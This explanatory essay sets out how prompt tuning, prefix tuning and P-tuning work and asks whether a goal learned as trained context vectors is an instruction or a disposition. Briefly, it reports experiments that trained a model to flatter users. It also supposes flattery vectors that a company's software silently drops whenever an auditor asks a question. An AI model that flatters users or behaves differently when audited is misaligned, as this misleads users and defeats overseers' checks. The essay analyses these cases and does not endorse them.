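# Prompt tuning and prefix tuning: is a goal learned as context an instruction or a disposition?

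## The parts of a language model that the question turns on

Prompt tuning, prefix tuning and P-tuning adapt a large language model to a particular task. Each method trains a small set of vectors (lists of numbers) that the model takes in as context along with the user's text, and normally leaves the model itself unchanged. *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* (Lester and Constant, 2022) describes adapting a Google model of 11 billion parameters by training about 20 thousand numbers, or one for every 550,000 parameters in the model.

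Gradient descent produces these vectors, just as it produces a model's weights, but they sit where a written prompt would sit. So if someone uses them to give a model a goal, it is not obvious whether the model has received an instruction (a directive it could understand and then follow or decline) or acquired a disposition (a standing tendency to behave in a certain way). To see why, the reader needs a rough picture of how a language model works, especially of which parts stay fixed from one use to the next.

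### Tokens, embeddings and layers

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To generate an answer, software picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A prompt is text that the model continues in this way. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" a likely continuation is "Charles", and then "Darwin", because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers. Developers strengthen this pattern with instruction tuning, which is further training on questions, instructions and suitable responses. So at this level of description, even a plain request like "Be concise" works by making short continuations more probable.

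A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It first replaces each token with its embedding, the vector that represents that token as input to the network. The embeddings form a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 16,384 numbers in each embedding.

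The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 126 in that model. Each layer adds to the vector at every position, so a vector that at first represents only the word "bank" can come to represent the bank of a pond. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Soft prompts are possible because the network uses a token only to select a row of the embedding table. After that, it multiplies and adds vectors, which it can do just as well with a vector that isn't in the table.

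### Attention and the KV cache

This layered design is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Its central operation is attention, which carries information from one position to another. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". When the model reaches "it", the word could still refer to the chicken or the road, so a useful vector for "it" has to draw on both.

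To do this, the layer takes the current vector $x_i$ at each position and multiplies it by three matrices of weights, which yields a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query at "it" with the key at each position up to that point. The better the match, the more of that position's value goes into the result:

$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

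$d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The right-hand formula turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. With two positions and scaled scores of 2 and 0, the shares would be about 0.88 and 0.12. A layer makes many such comparisons in parallel.

The three matrices are weights, which are numbers that training sets and that determine how the model processes any input. The weights are the same for every text, but the queries, keys and values depend on both the weights and the text, so they vary from one text to another.

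Attention is also the only step at which one token can affect another, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out. The other main part of a layer, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. So if a conversation begins with "Be concise", those words can influence the answer only through the keys and values that the layers compute at their positions.

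Software stores those keys and values in the KV cache. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that producing the next token requires only the current position's query, but it requires the keys and values for every position so far, which would be wasteful to recompute each time. The cache therefore grows with every token. Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonCACHE*, call it the model's "working memory". The comparison is fair in at least one respect, because the cache's contents come from one particular stretch of text, while the same weights are used for every conversation.

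The context slot is the place in the computation where material enters at run time for the model to attend to. A written prompt fills it with vectors derived from ordinary tokens. The three tuning methods put trained vectors there, either among the embeddings or directly among the keys and values.

### Gradient descent, freezing and LoRA

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, software calculates whether slightly increasing each adjustable number would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The software then moves each number slightly in the direction that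 lowers the loss, and repeats this with more text. In symbols, each step is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size.

Gradient descent can adjust any numbers that affect the loss smoothly, including numbers other than the model's weights. Freezing the weights means leaving them out of the update and training something else. In prompt tuning, Lester and Constant compare the model's prediction with the right answer, carry the error back through the whole network to compute gradients, and update only the new vectors. The gradients for these vectors depend on the frozen weights, so training fits the vectors to one particular network.

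*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes the two usual ways to adapt a model after its initial training: fine-tuning its parameters on labelled examples, or prompting it with a description of the task. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each task needs its own full-size copy of the model, which for OpenAI's GPT-3 means 175 billion numbers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to train far fewer numbers. It keeps an original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and trains an addition to it, $W = W_0 + BA$, where $B$ has few columns and $A$ has few rows. If $W_0$ is 12,288 × 12,288, it contains about 151 million numbers, while a $B$ with four columns and an $A$ with four rows contain about 98,000 together. $B$ is zero at the start of training, so the model is initially unchanged.

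LoRA also freezes the original weights, so freezing alone cannot distinguish an instruction from a disposition. The difference is where the trained numbers act. In LoRA, the product $BA$ multiplies every vector that passes through the matrix, whichever token it belongs to. Engineers can also add $BA$ to $W_0$ permanently, and the model then runs like any fully fine-tuned one. LoRA is therefore a fair standard example of training a behaviour into the weights.

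### Three ways to keep an answer short

Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its answers short. She can place the words "Be concise" ahead of the user's question. She can collect questions with short answers and use them to train four vectors that go in the same place. Or she can use the same collection to train a LoRA update. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $\theta$ the original weights, the probability of an answer is, in the three cases:

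- with the written prompt, $p_\theta(y \mid \text{“Be concise”}, x)$
- with the trained vectors, $p_\theta(y \mid v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, x)$
- with the LoRA update, $p_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(y \mid x)$

The written prompt looks like an instruction, because somebody chose its words for their meaning and the answers get shorter when the words are there. The LoRA update looks like a disposition, since the altered model tends to be brief even though the input doesn't ask for brevity. The four vectors are harder to classify. They stand to the right of the bar in the notation, with the words, but nobody wrote them. Gradient descent found them, as it found $\Delta\theta$, because they made short answers more probable. Gupta and colleagues call their version of prefix tuning "a middle path between in-context and in-weight learning". That reasonably describes the mechanism, but it leaves open whether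 a goal instilled this way is more like an instruction or a disposition.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the trained-vector case in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained a single new embedding for Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and kept everything else frozen. The embedding served as a made-up word in the request "Give me a ___ answer", which followed each of 700 training questions. The model's answers averaged 787 words by default, and the short answers in the training set averaged 90. On 100 new questions, the made-up word closed 105% of that gap, giving answers of roughly 55 words, shorter than the training examples. The method was much weaker when the aim was long answers, closing only 36% of the gap. This is also a less pure case than four bare vectors, because the made-up word sat inside an English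 sentence that already asked for some kind of answer.

Watching what the model does may not be enough to sort the three cases. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for moving the effect of a prompt into the weights. A "teacher" model has the prompt in its context and a "student" model does not. The student writes answers, and training adjusts its weights until the probabilities it gives to each token are close to the teacher's. To the extent that this works with "Be concise", the two models give the same short answers to the same questions, even though only the teacher has the instruction in its context. Any difference between instruction and disposition must then be in how the brevity comes about, or in what happens to it when circumstances change.

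### Inspecting and withdrawing a goal

The classification matters partly because it bears on whether a goal is the system's own or one that somebody gave it. Hewitt and colleagues trained another made-up word to produce flattery. If a deployed model flatters its users because an operator told it to, the flattery is mainly evidence about the operator, and the same model may be blunt elsewhere. If the flattery is a disposition of the model, people should expect it wherever they use the model. It is unclear which conclusion to draw when the flattery comes from trained vectors.

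A goal in a written prompt can also be quick to find and remove. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction to be brief that Anthropic added to the standing prompt of its coding tool on April 16, 2026. It included the line "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail." After complaints about quality, staff removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on April 20. Neither reading the instruction nor several weeks of testing before release had revealed the harm, but once staff suspected the prompt, they had only a short text to search and could delete the instruction.

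OpenAI had more trouble with a habit stored in its models' weights. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 but found the source only months later, after launching GPT-5.4. A training reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. The reward applied only when the written "Nerdy" prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI retired the personality and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and also showed the habit. OpenAI added a written instruction to its coding tool to counter it. These are two anecdotes from two companies. A LoRA update that engineers have kept separate would also be far easier to remove than this habit was, because they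 can subtract it from the weights.

Trained vectors are easy to remove, and the frozen model then behaves as it did before, but they are harder to inspect. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) uses soft prefixes, which are trained vectors at the start of the input, to probe how stable a model's judgments about syllogisms are. It studies a prefix through its effects rather than by looking for a sentence the prefix might stand for. The researchers examine which answers the prefix changes and which it leaves alone, whether it still works on new wordings, and where in the network its effect appears. People study dispositions in much the same way, by varying the circumstances and observing the results.

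"Goal" has a broad meaning here. The experiments mostly instil tasks, such as judging whether two questions are duplicates, along with styles like brevity and traits like flattery or a tendency to refuse. Few instil anything like a long-term aim that a system would plan around, and we can't safely assume that such an aim would behave the same way.

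## How prompt tuning, prefix tuning and P-tuning work

The developer who wants short answers has to choose where her four vectors enter the network, which values they start from, and what training should make more probable. In 2021 three research groups published methods for training such vectors: prefix tuning, P-tuning and prompt tuning, which is the simplest.

### Prompt tuning

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) used T5, a family of five Google models with about 77 million to 11 billion parameters. A T5 model has one stack of layers, the encoder, that processes the input and another, the decoder, that writes the answer. The researchers recast every task as writing text. For instance, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the model writes the name of the right category, such as "entailment".

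Suppose the input has $n$ tokens and each embedding contains $e$ numbers. Looking up the tokens gives a matrix with $n$ rows and $e$ columns. Prompt tuning adds a second matrix $P$, with $p$ rows and $e$ columns, on top of the first. The network then processes $p+n$ rows, and it treats the new ones exactly like the others. Training looks for the $P$ that makes the correct answers in the training set as probable as possible:

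$$\max_{P}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\log p_\theta(y\mid P,x)$$

Training changes only $P$ and keeps the weights $\theta$ frozen, so $P$ is all that Lester and colleagues had to save. They trained for 30,000 steps with 32 examples in each, using a learning rate of 0.3, compared with 0.001 when they trained the model's own weights.

In the largest T5 model, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480. Lester and colleagues used 100 vectors in most of their experiments, which makes 409,600 numbers, or about 0.004% of the model's total. Each training step still involves the whole network, so the computation does not shrink in the same proportion. With 100 vectors, the largest model took almost four hours on 16 of Google's TPU chips to learn BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

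Gradient descent needs starting values for $P$, and Lester and colleagues compared three kinds: random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the embeddings of words drawn from the 5,000 most common in T5's vocabulary, and the embeddings of the possible answers, with any leftover rows filled using common words.

A developer could also start from the embeddings of "Be concise". Before training, her soft prompt would be identical to the written prompt, so the model would respond to both in the same way. Each training step would then move the vectors slightly to make the training answers more probable. If the written prompt is an instruction and the finished vectors are something else, it is hard to identify the step at which they changed.

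### Prefix tuning

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, observed that the right context can steer a model without any change to its weights. For example, if "Barack" comes first, "Obama" becomes much more likely. But plain instructions like "summarize the following table in one sentence" failed in preliminary tests with OpenAI's GPT-2 and with BART, an encoder-decoder model. So they used gradient descent to search for a context that would work.

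Their trained vectors act at every layer. In prompt tuning the developer controls only the bottom row at each new position, and the frozen layers compute everything above it. Prefix tuning skips that computation and sets the keys and values at the new positions directly. At layer $\ell$, attention then works with

$$K^{(\ell)}=[K_P^{(\ell)};\,K_x^{(\ell)}],\qquad V^{(\ell)}=[V_P^{(\ell)};\,V_x^{(\ell)}]$$

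where training supplies the parts marked $P$ and the model computes the parts marked $x$ from the text, as usual. The prefix is in effect a few ready-made entries in the KV cache.

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and each key and each value has 1,024 numbers. One position in the prefix therefore takes 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers, and a prefix of length five takes 245,760. Li and Liang round this to 250,000, or about 0.1% of the model's 345 million parameters. Five vectors at the input layer would take 5,120 numbers, 48 times fewer.

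Prefix tuning's extra parameters let it do more than prompt tuning can in GPT-2. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the user's text can't affect a soft prompt placed in front of it. The soft prompt therefore always produces the same keys and values at each layer. Some prefix could supply those same keys and values, but most prefixes have no matching soft prompt. In T5's encoder, every position can attend to every other, so the vectors at the prompt's positions depend on the user's text. Lester and colleagues regard this as an advantage of prompt tuning.

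Li and Liang tested how much it helps to train vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. They used E2E, a dataset in which the model turns a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence or two, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with sentences that people wrote. The full prefix scored 69.7. Ten trained vectors at the input layer alone scored 62.2, and twenty did no better. Li and Liang conclude that prefixes have the most expressive power, followed by soft prompts and then written prompts.

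Training the keys and values directly was unstable. Small changes to the step size or starting values greatly affected the result. Li and Liang instead gave each position a shorter row of 512 numbers and trained a feed-forward network to expand it to the full 49,152. A single 512-by-49,152 matrix would have about 25 million entries, a hundred times as many as the prefix. After training, they run the network one last time, save its output as the prefix and discard the network. The network changes the path gradient descent takes, but the saved prefix is still an ordinary set of keys and values.

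Starting values mattered most when there were few training examples. Random values gave poor and erratic results. Starting from the model's own activations for real words worked much better, even when the words were irrelevant, like "elephant". Relevant words like "summarization" worked slightly better than irrelevant ones.

### P-tuning

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) wrote *GPT Understands, Too* in response to the fragility of written prompts. In their example, BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides, has to predict which country a place is in. With the prompt "[X] is located in which country? [Y]." it was right 31.4% of the time. Adding the word "In" before the blank raised this to 51.1%.

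P-tuning puts trained vectors among the words of the input, following a template that fixes the order of the parts. Take the prompt "The capital of Britain is ___". "Britain" is the input and the blank is where the answer goes. The remaining words only frame the question, so P-tuning can replace them with trained vectors:

$$[\,v_1,\dots,v_i,\ x,\ v_{i+1},\dots,v_m,\ \text{blank}\,]$$

The template can also keep a few real words, such as "capital", or punctuation marks. Liu and colleagues call these anchors. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a question mark after the second sentence made a large difference. A prompt like this is partly written and partly trained, much like Hewitt and colleagues' made-up word inside an English request.

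Liu and colleagues also expected trouble if they trained the vectors directly. The embeddings of real words sit far apart, so small steps from a random start might get stuck at a poor solution. The researchers also thought the vectors in a prompt should depend on each other, as words in a phrase do. They therefore produced the vectors with a small encoder, made of an LSTM (an older kind of network for sequences) that runs over the list in both directions, followed by a two-layer feed-forward network. Adjusting the encoder changes all the vectors together. After training, they discarded the encoder and kept its output, as in prefix tuning.

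P-tuning freezes the model's weights in some experiments but not in others. Liu and colleagues kept them fixed on LAMA, a test of factual recall. With three trained vectors before the subject and three after it, MegatronLM, an 11-billion-parameter model, gave the right answer 64.2% of the time, up from 23.1% with handwritten prompts. But on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of English-understanding tasks, they trained the vectors and the model's weights together.

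The SuperGLUE results therefore do not isolate the effect of the trained vectors. GPT-2 Medium averaged 63.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, 74.9 with a handwritten prompt included during fine-tuning, and 75.6 with P-tuning. So most of the improvement came from having some prompt during fine-tuning, and replacing the handwritten one with trained vectors added only 0.7 points. Deleting the vectors also would not restore the original GPT-2, because training changed the model's weights too. Later descriptions often omit this. Li, Su and Collier (2025), in *A Survey on Prompt Tuning*, describe P-tuning as a method that freezes the model, which is true of the LAMA experiments but not the SuperGLUE ones.

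Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *P-Tuning v2*, kept the model frozen throughout. Despite its name, their method is closer to prefix tuning than to P-tuning because it places trained vectors at every layer. They acknowledge that the idea was not new. Their contribution was to make it work on models and tasks where soft prompts at the input layer had failed.

Training vectors at every layer could work much better than training them only at the input layer. On SQuAD 1.1, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, the 355-million-parameter model RoBERTa-large scored 94.6 with full fine-tuning. The score is F1, which runs to 100 and gives credit for partly correct answers. Trained vectors at every layer reached 94.4, while those at the input layer alone reached only 12.0. The depth of the vectors seemed to matter more than their number. In one test on a 24-layer BERT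 model, vectors in layers 17 to 24 alone did almost as well as vectors in all 24.

P-tuning v2 also trains something outside the context slot. It normally replaces the model's next-word output layer with a new classification layer, which converts the final vectors into one of the task's labels. To check how much the new layer contributed, Liu and colleagues put the original output layer back. Scores on four tasks fell by 0.2 to 1.8 points, so most of the effect must have come from the trained context vectors.

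### The results that made the methods popular

Lester and colleagues' main result was that the gap between prompt tuning and full fine-tuning narrowed as T5 models grew. On SuperGLUE, prompt tuning did clearly worse with small models, but at 11 billion parameters it matched even a version of fine-tuning that learned all the tasks jointly. The soft prompt had less than 1/20,000 as many task-specific parameters.

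They also compared prompt tuning with GPT-3 given a written prompt and a few examples. With a soft prompt, a T5 model less than one 220th of GPT-3's size beat it. This shows how well the method worked, but not that trained vectors are a better way of phrasing the same request, because GPT-3 had only the examples that fitted in its prompt, while the soft prompt for BoolQ was trained on more than 9,000.

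The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, also performed well with almost any prompt design. A single vector was enough for strong results, and the starting values made no visible difference. Smaller models usually needed more than one vector, though using more than 20 brought little further gain. These models did best when training started from the names of the possible answers. Lester and colleagues suggest that a larger model needs less signal to produce a given behaviour.

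Lester and colleagues' most revealing comparison concerns T5's original training. Google trained it on text with pieces cut out and a special marker in each gap, and the model had to write the missing pieces, each after its marker. T5 had therefore never produced an ordinary sentence, and it always began its output with a marker. Fine-tuning can easily change this, but they suspected that a prompt could not, because it leaves the decoder's weights unchanged.

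Prompt tuning worked well with only two of the five sizes of the original T5 model. On many tasks, the mid-sized models never learned to give a valid answer and scored zero. Lester and colleagues solved the problem by first training the weights for up to 100,000 more steps on ordinary text continuation. They did this once for each model, then used the same frozen weights for every task. The soft prompts that matched fine-tuning therefore relied on weights that had been prepared to respond to prompts. When the weights strongly favored different outputs, gradient descent usually failed to find vectors that could overcome them.

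They then tested whether soft prompts generalise better than full fine-tuning. They trained on SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia articles, and tested on questions about other kinds of text without further training. On TextbookQA, which uses school textbooks, prompt tuning scored 66.8 F1, 12.5 points above full fine-tuning's 54.3. The differences on the other five datasets were much smaller, ranging from +1.2 points in prompt tuning's favour to −1.8 and averaging about −0.1. They also trained on one of two paraphrase datasets and tested on the other. Prompt tuning scored about three points higher in one direction, and the result was mixed in the other.

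Li and Liang's results for prefix tuning vary more by task. For turning tables into text, a prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as the model equalled or beat full fine-tuning. With between 50 and 500 training examples, it was ahead by 2.9 BLEU points on average. Prefix tuning did worse than fine-tuning at summarising news articles. On XSUM, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, fine-tuning scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a human-written text. Prefix tuning scored 36.05 when the prefix was 2% of the model's size and 35.05 when it was 0.1%. Li and Liang point out that XSUM has far more training examples and much longer inputs than the table datasets, and that summarising may be a more complex task.

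Prefixes also handled unfamiliar topics better than fine-tuning did. On WebNLG, where the model describes facts from an encyclopedia, GPT-2 Medium was tested on categories missing from its training set and scored 27.7 after fine-tuning and 45.6 with a prefix. Li and Liang found similar gains with adapters, which are small trained layers inserted between the frozen ones and add nothing to the context. Adapters scored 45.1 at the same size as the prefix and 48.3 at a larger size. The benefit therefore seems to come from leaving the original weights alone, so it is not good evidence that learning a task as context makes the model apply it more flexibly, as a person might apply an instruction. The benefit was also much smaller in GPT-2 Large, where fine-tuning scored 43.1 and the prefix 47.7.

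### How the methods fare today

LoRA has since become the usual choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates it "Standard" and both prompt tuning and prefix tuning "Niche".

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that few people now use prefix tuning on leading open models, which they attribute to lower accuracy and unstable training. Prompt tuning, prefix tuning and P-tuning remain easy to try, and Hugging Face covers all three in *Soft prompts*, a guide to its widely used software library.

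Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *PEFT-Bench*, give the broadest recent comparison. They adapted Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of 8 billion parameters, to 27 datasets with seven different methods. LoRA averaged 80.1. P-tuning averaged 51.7, prompt tuning 50.0 and prefix tuning 45.9. The averages hide some wild swings between tasks:

| Task | No training | Prompt tuning | Prefix tuning | P-tuning | LoRA |
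|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 59.2 | 59.9 | 48.0 | 85.7 | 91.1 |
| RTE (the same question, with less training data) | 69.7 | 68.7 | 72.5 | 0.0 | 85.7 |
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 73.8 | 79.5 | 7.5 | 92.3 | 97.8 |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 56.7 | 55.7 | 85.7 | 30.7 | 88.0 |
| GSM8K (harder arithmetic problems) | 79.2 | 73.6 | 37.8 | 49.2 | 69.1 |

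P-tuning comes close to LoRA on COPA but scores zero on RTE. Belanec and colleagues explain that such zeros mostly arose when a model began giving the same answer to every input. Prompt tuning's failures were less obvious, but on 21 of the 27 datasets the model did worse with its soft prompt than with no training.

These figures probably make prompt tuning look worse than it is. Belanec and colleagues used one step size, 0.00005, for every method and did little tuning of other settings. Lester and colleagues used a step size 6,000 times larger. The two groups used different optimisation software, so the step sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the soft prompts in the benchmark may hardly have moved from their starting values. That would explain why prompt tuning's scores are often so close to those of the untrained model. The small step size is a weaker explanation for prefix tuning's poor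 results, because Li and Liang used the same one successfully on GPT-2. The benchmark does establish that LoRA works with ordinary settings and that the context methods often don't. Li and colleagues likewise list sensitivity to step size and starting values among the main unsolved problems of prompt tuning.

Trained vectors also take up context. A soft prompt of 100 vectors adds 100 positions to every input, and the model has to process them. Going by the scores in *PEFT-Bench*, this added roughly a third to the computation, an increase that large because the benchmark's inputs are short. Prefix tuning added almost no computation, since its keys and values are ready in advance. In a model that processes text from left to right, a developer could avoid most of a soft prompt's extra computation by computing its keys and values once and storing them.

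The lost context space matters less than it used to. GPT-3 accepted 2,048 tokens, so 100 vectors took up about 5% of its context. In a model that accepts 128,000 tokens, they take up less than 0.1%. A LoRA update still has the advantage that it adds no computation when the model runs, once it is merged into the weights.

Longer contexts create a different problem, however, because the prefix and the text must split attention shares that add up to one. If every position matched equally well, a prefix of length five would get about 5% of the attention alongside 100 tokens of text, and 0.05% alongside 10,000. Real matches are far from equal, and training can make a prefix attract more than its numerical share. Wang and colleagues still argue that prefix tuning does badly on modern models mainly because of this trade-off, in which a long prefix can take too much attention from the text and a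 long text can take too much from the prefix.

To remove this competition, they replace the prefix with a trained matrix, and each attention layer adds the matrix's output to its own result. In tests with few training examples, this beat ordinary prefix tuning by 29.4% on average and LoRA by 8.1%. However, it is no longer clearly a context method, because the model does not attend to the matrix as it attends to words. The addition can also be large. *PEML* (2026) puts it at about 537 million numbers, many times the size of a typical LoRA update.

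*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* offers a further reason for LoRA's lead.

A 2026 review points out that prompt and prefix tuning do not directly change a model's feed-forward layers, where many researchers think it stores factual knowledge. LoRA can change them.

Training very few numbers is still enough in some settings. *Parameter-efficient Prompt Tuning of Vision Foundation Model With Adaptive Focal Loss* (2026) describes a screening system for mild cognitive impairment, built on a frozen image model. With three trained vectors of 384 numbers each, 1,152 in all, the system detected more of the impaired cases than either of two LoRA versions with at least 60 times as many trained numbers. This is only one narrow task, but the result fits the older finding that these methods do well when there is little to learn.

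Prefix tuning has also recently been used to replace long documents. A company might ask a model hundreds of questions about the same financial report, and keeping the whole report in the KV cache each time takes a lot of memory. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) train a much smaller set of keys and values to stand in for the report. They start from the keys and values of real text because training from a random start is unstable. The trained set takes up as much memory as an ordinary prompt of the same length.

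The results depended on how they trained the vectors. When they trained them to predict the document's own text, the model could recite the document perfectly but became worse at answering other questions about it. They then had the model generate conversations about the document and trained the vectors on these by context distillation, with a teacher that had the full document in its context. On average, the vectors trained this way matched the results of having the full document in context while using 38.6 times less memory, and they outperformed a LoRA update trained for the same purpose. Gupta and colleagues' ReasonCACHE applies prefix tuning to reasoning.

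The *Cartridges* recipe suggests another way for the developer who wants short answers to train her vectors. She could train them to reproduce the effect of the words "Be concise" on the model, instead of using her collection of short answers. She would still put the vectors in the same place and use gradient descent, but the training target would be the model's own response to an instruction.

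## What makes something an instruction or a disposition

A developer who trains vectors to reproduce the effect of "Be concise" may not have given the model an instruction. Suppose a diner wants less salty soup. He can ask the cook to use less salt, or secretly swap the salt shaker for one with smaller holes. The soup comes out the same, but only the first method gives the cook an instruction. Philosophers have written a good deal about this difference, mostly as it applies to people.

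### Instructions

John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) sorts the things people do with words into five classes. One class is directives, such as orders, requests and pleas, in which a speaker tries to get a hearer to do something. According to his earlier book *Speech Acts* (1969), a sincere request requires that the speaker wants the hearer to do the thing, that the hearer is able to do it, and that it isn't obvious the hearer would do it anyway. An order also requires the speaker to have authority over the hearer.

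A directive has both a content and a force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates this with "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut". All three have the same content, that the door is shut, but the first is a question, the second an order and the third an assertion. Trained vectors that only brought up the topic of short answers would therefore not be an instruction to be brief, because they would have the content without the force.

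Words alone do not make a speech act either. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep has promised nothing. Some speech acts also need the right response from the hearer, as a bet needs someone to accept it. This response is usually called uptake. For an instruction, uptake means the addressee understands that it has been told to do something, and what. It does not require obedience, so a person who understands "Be concise" but rambles anyway has still received the instruction.

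In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Grice rejected the idea that a sign means something if, roughly, it tends to produce a certain attitude in an audience. That idea would make meaning a kind of disposition. Many things affect what people think or do without meaning anything. Seeing a man put on his coat may lead you to think he is going for a walk, but he hasn't told you so.

On Grice's view, a speaker who means something intends to produce an effect in the audience, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention. In one of his examples, Grice wants a greedy man to leave his room. If Grice throws a banknote out of the window, the man will go after it, but Grice hasn't told him to leave. If Grice points at the door, he has told him to leave, because he is relying on the man to see what he wants.

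These conditions may be too strict as a definition of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a mathematics teacher who wants her class to believe a theorem because of the proof, not because she wants them to believe it. People also talk to babies and broken photocopiers. But the last condition is still useful for the question about trained vectors because it identifies how an instruction normally works. The pointing finger and the banknote both get the man out of the room, but only the finger works because he understands what it means.

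Philosophers draw a similar line between following a rule and merely conforming to one. A planet conforms to the law of gravity but has no representation of it. Wilfrid Sellars, in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), described an intermediate case, the dance of bees. A bee's turns and wiggles occur because they belong to a pattern that natural selection favoured, although the bee has no rule in mind. The developer's vectors produce at least this kind of behaviour. The model's answers are short because training favoured vectors that made them short. It is a further question whether anything in the model represents a request for short answers and guides its behaviour accordingly.

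### Dispositions

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that to call something brittle is to say what to expect if something hits it, not to report an event inside it. He treated much of human character the same way. To call a man vain is to say, roughly, that when he sees a chance to win admiration, he does whatever he thinks will win it.

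Ryle also noticed that many dispositions appear in more than one way. A hard object resists denting and makes a sharp sound when struck. A set of vectors that makes a model open every answer with "Great question!" has produced a narrow habit, but if the model also praises weak essays and gives in during arguments, it has something more like the trait of flattery.

The simplest way to make Ryle's idea precise is the conditional analysis:

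> A thing is disposed to give response $r$ to stimulus $s$ if and only if it would give $r$ if it underwent $s$.

C. B. Martin published a well-known objection in 1994, and David Lewis developed it in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). Lewis imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. If anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that toughens it, so it would not break. Until then, it is exactly like the other fragile glasses from the same production line. Its fragility is "finkish", meaning that the stimulus that should reveal the disposition would remove it.

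Lewis repaired the analysis by looking at what underlies the disposition. A thing is disposed to give response $r$ to stimulus $s$ if it has some intrinsic property $B$ such that, if it underwent $s$ and kept $B$ for long enough, $s$ and $B$ would together cause $r$. In a LoRA-tuned model that gives short answers, $s$ is a question, $r$ is a short answer and $B$ is the altered pattern of weights.

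Trained vectors could produce a finkish case. A company could load flattery vectors for its customers but have its software drop them whenever a question comes from an auditor. The auditor would never see any flattery, even though the system has everything it needs to flatter until the auditor's question arrives. This assumes that the vectors count as part of the system. The assumption matters because Lewis ties dispositions to a thing's intrinsic properties, though some philosophers also allow dispositions that depend partly on a thing's surroundings.

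Something can also block a disposition without removing it. Packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking, but the glass is still fragile. OpenAI's written instruction against mentioning goblins probably worked the same way. The weights still inclined the model to mention goblins, so anyone judging only by the coding tool's answers could have concluded that the disposition was gone.

### Desires

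Talk of giving a model a goal suggests that it might come to want something. Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) explains desire as a kind of disposition and contrasts it with belief. If you see that a door is open, a belief that it is shut tends to disappear, but a desire that it be shut tends to remain and dispose you to shut it.

This suggests testing the vectors by telling the model that its last answer was still too long. If the vectors gave the model a goal of answering briefly, it should try again and cut more. If they only made the answer more likely to end after fifty words, the feedback might make no difference.

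Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), quote a definition by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that ties desire more closely to belief. Someone who desires a thing, on this definition, is disposed to do whatever would probably bring it about if their beliefs were true. If a model wanted its answers to take up little space and came to believe that tables take less space than prose, it should start using tables. Desire is therefore a demanding kind of disposition, because the actions it leads to depend on everything else the agent believes.

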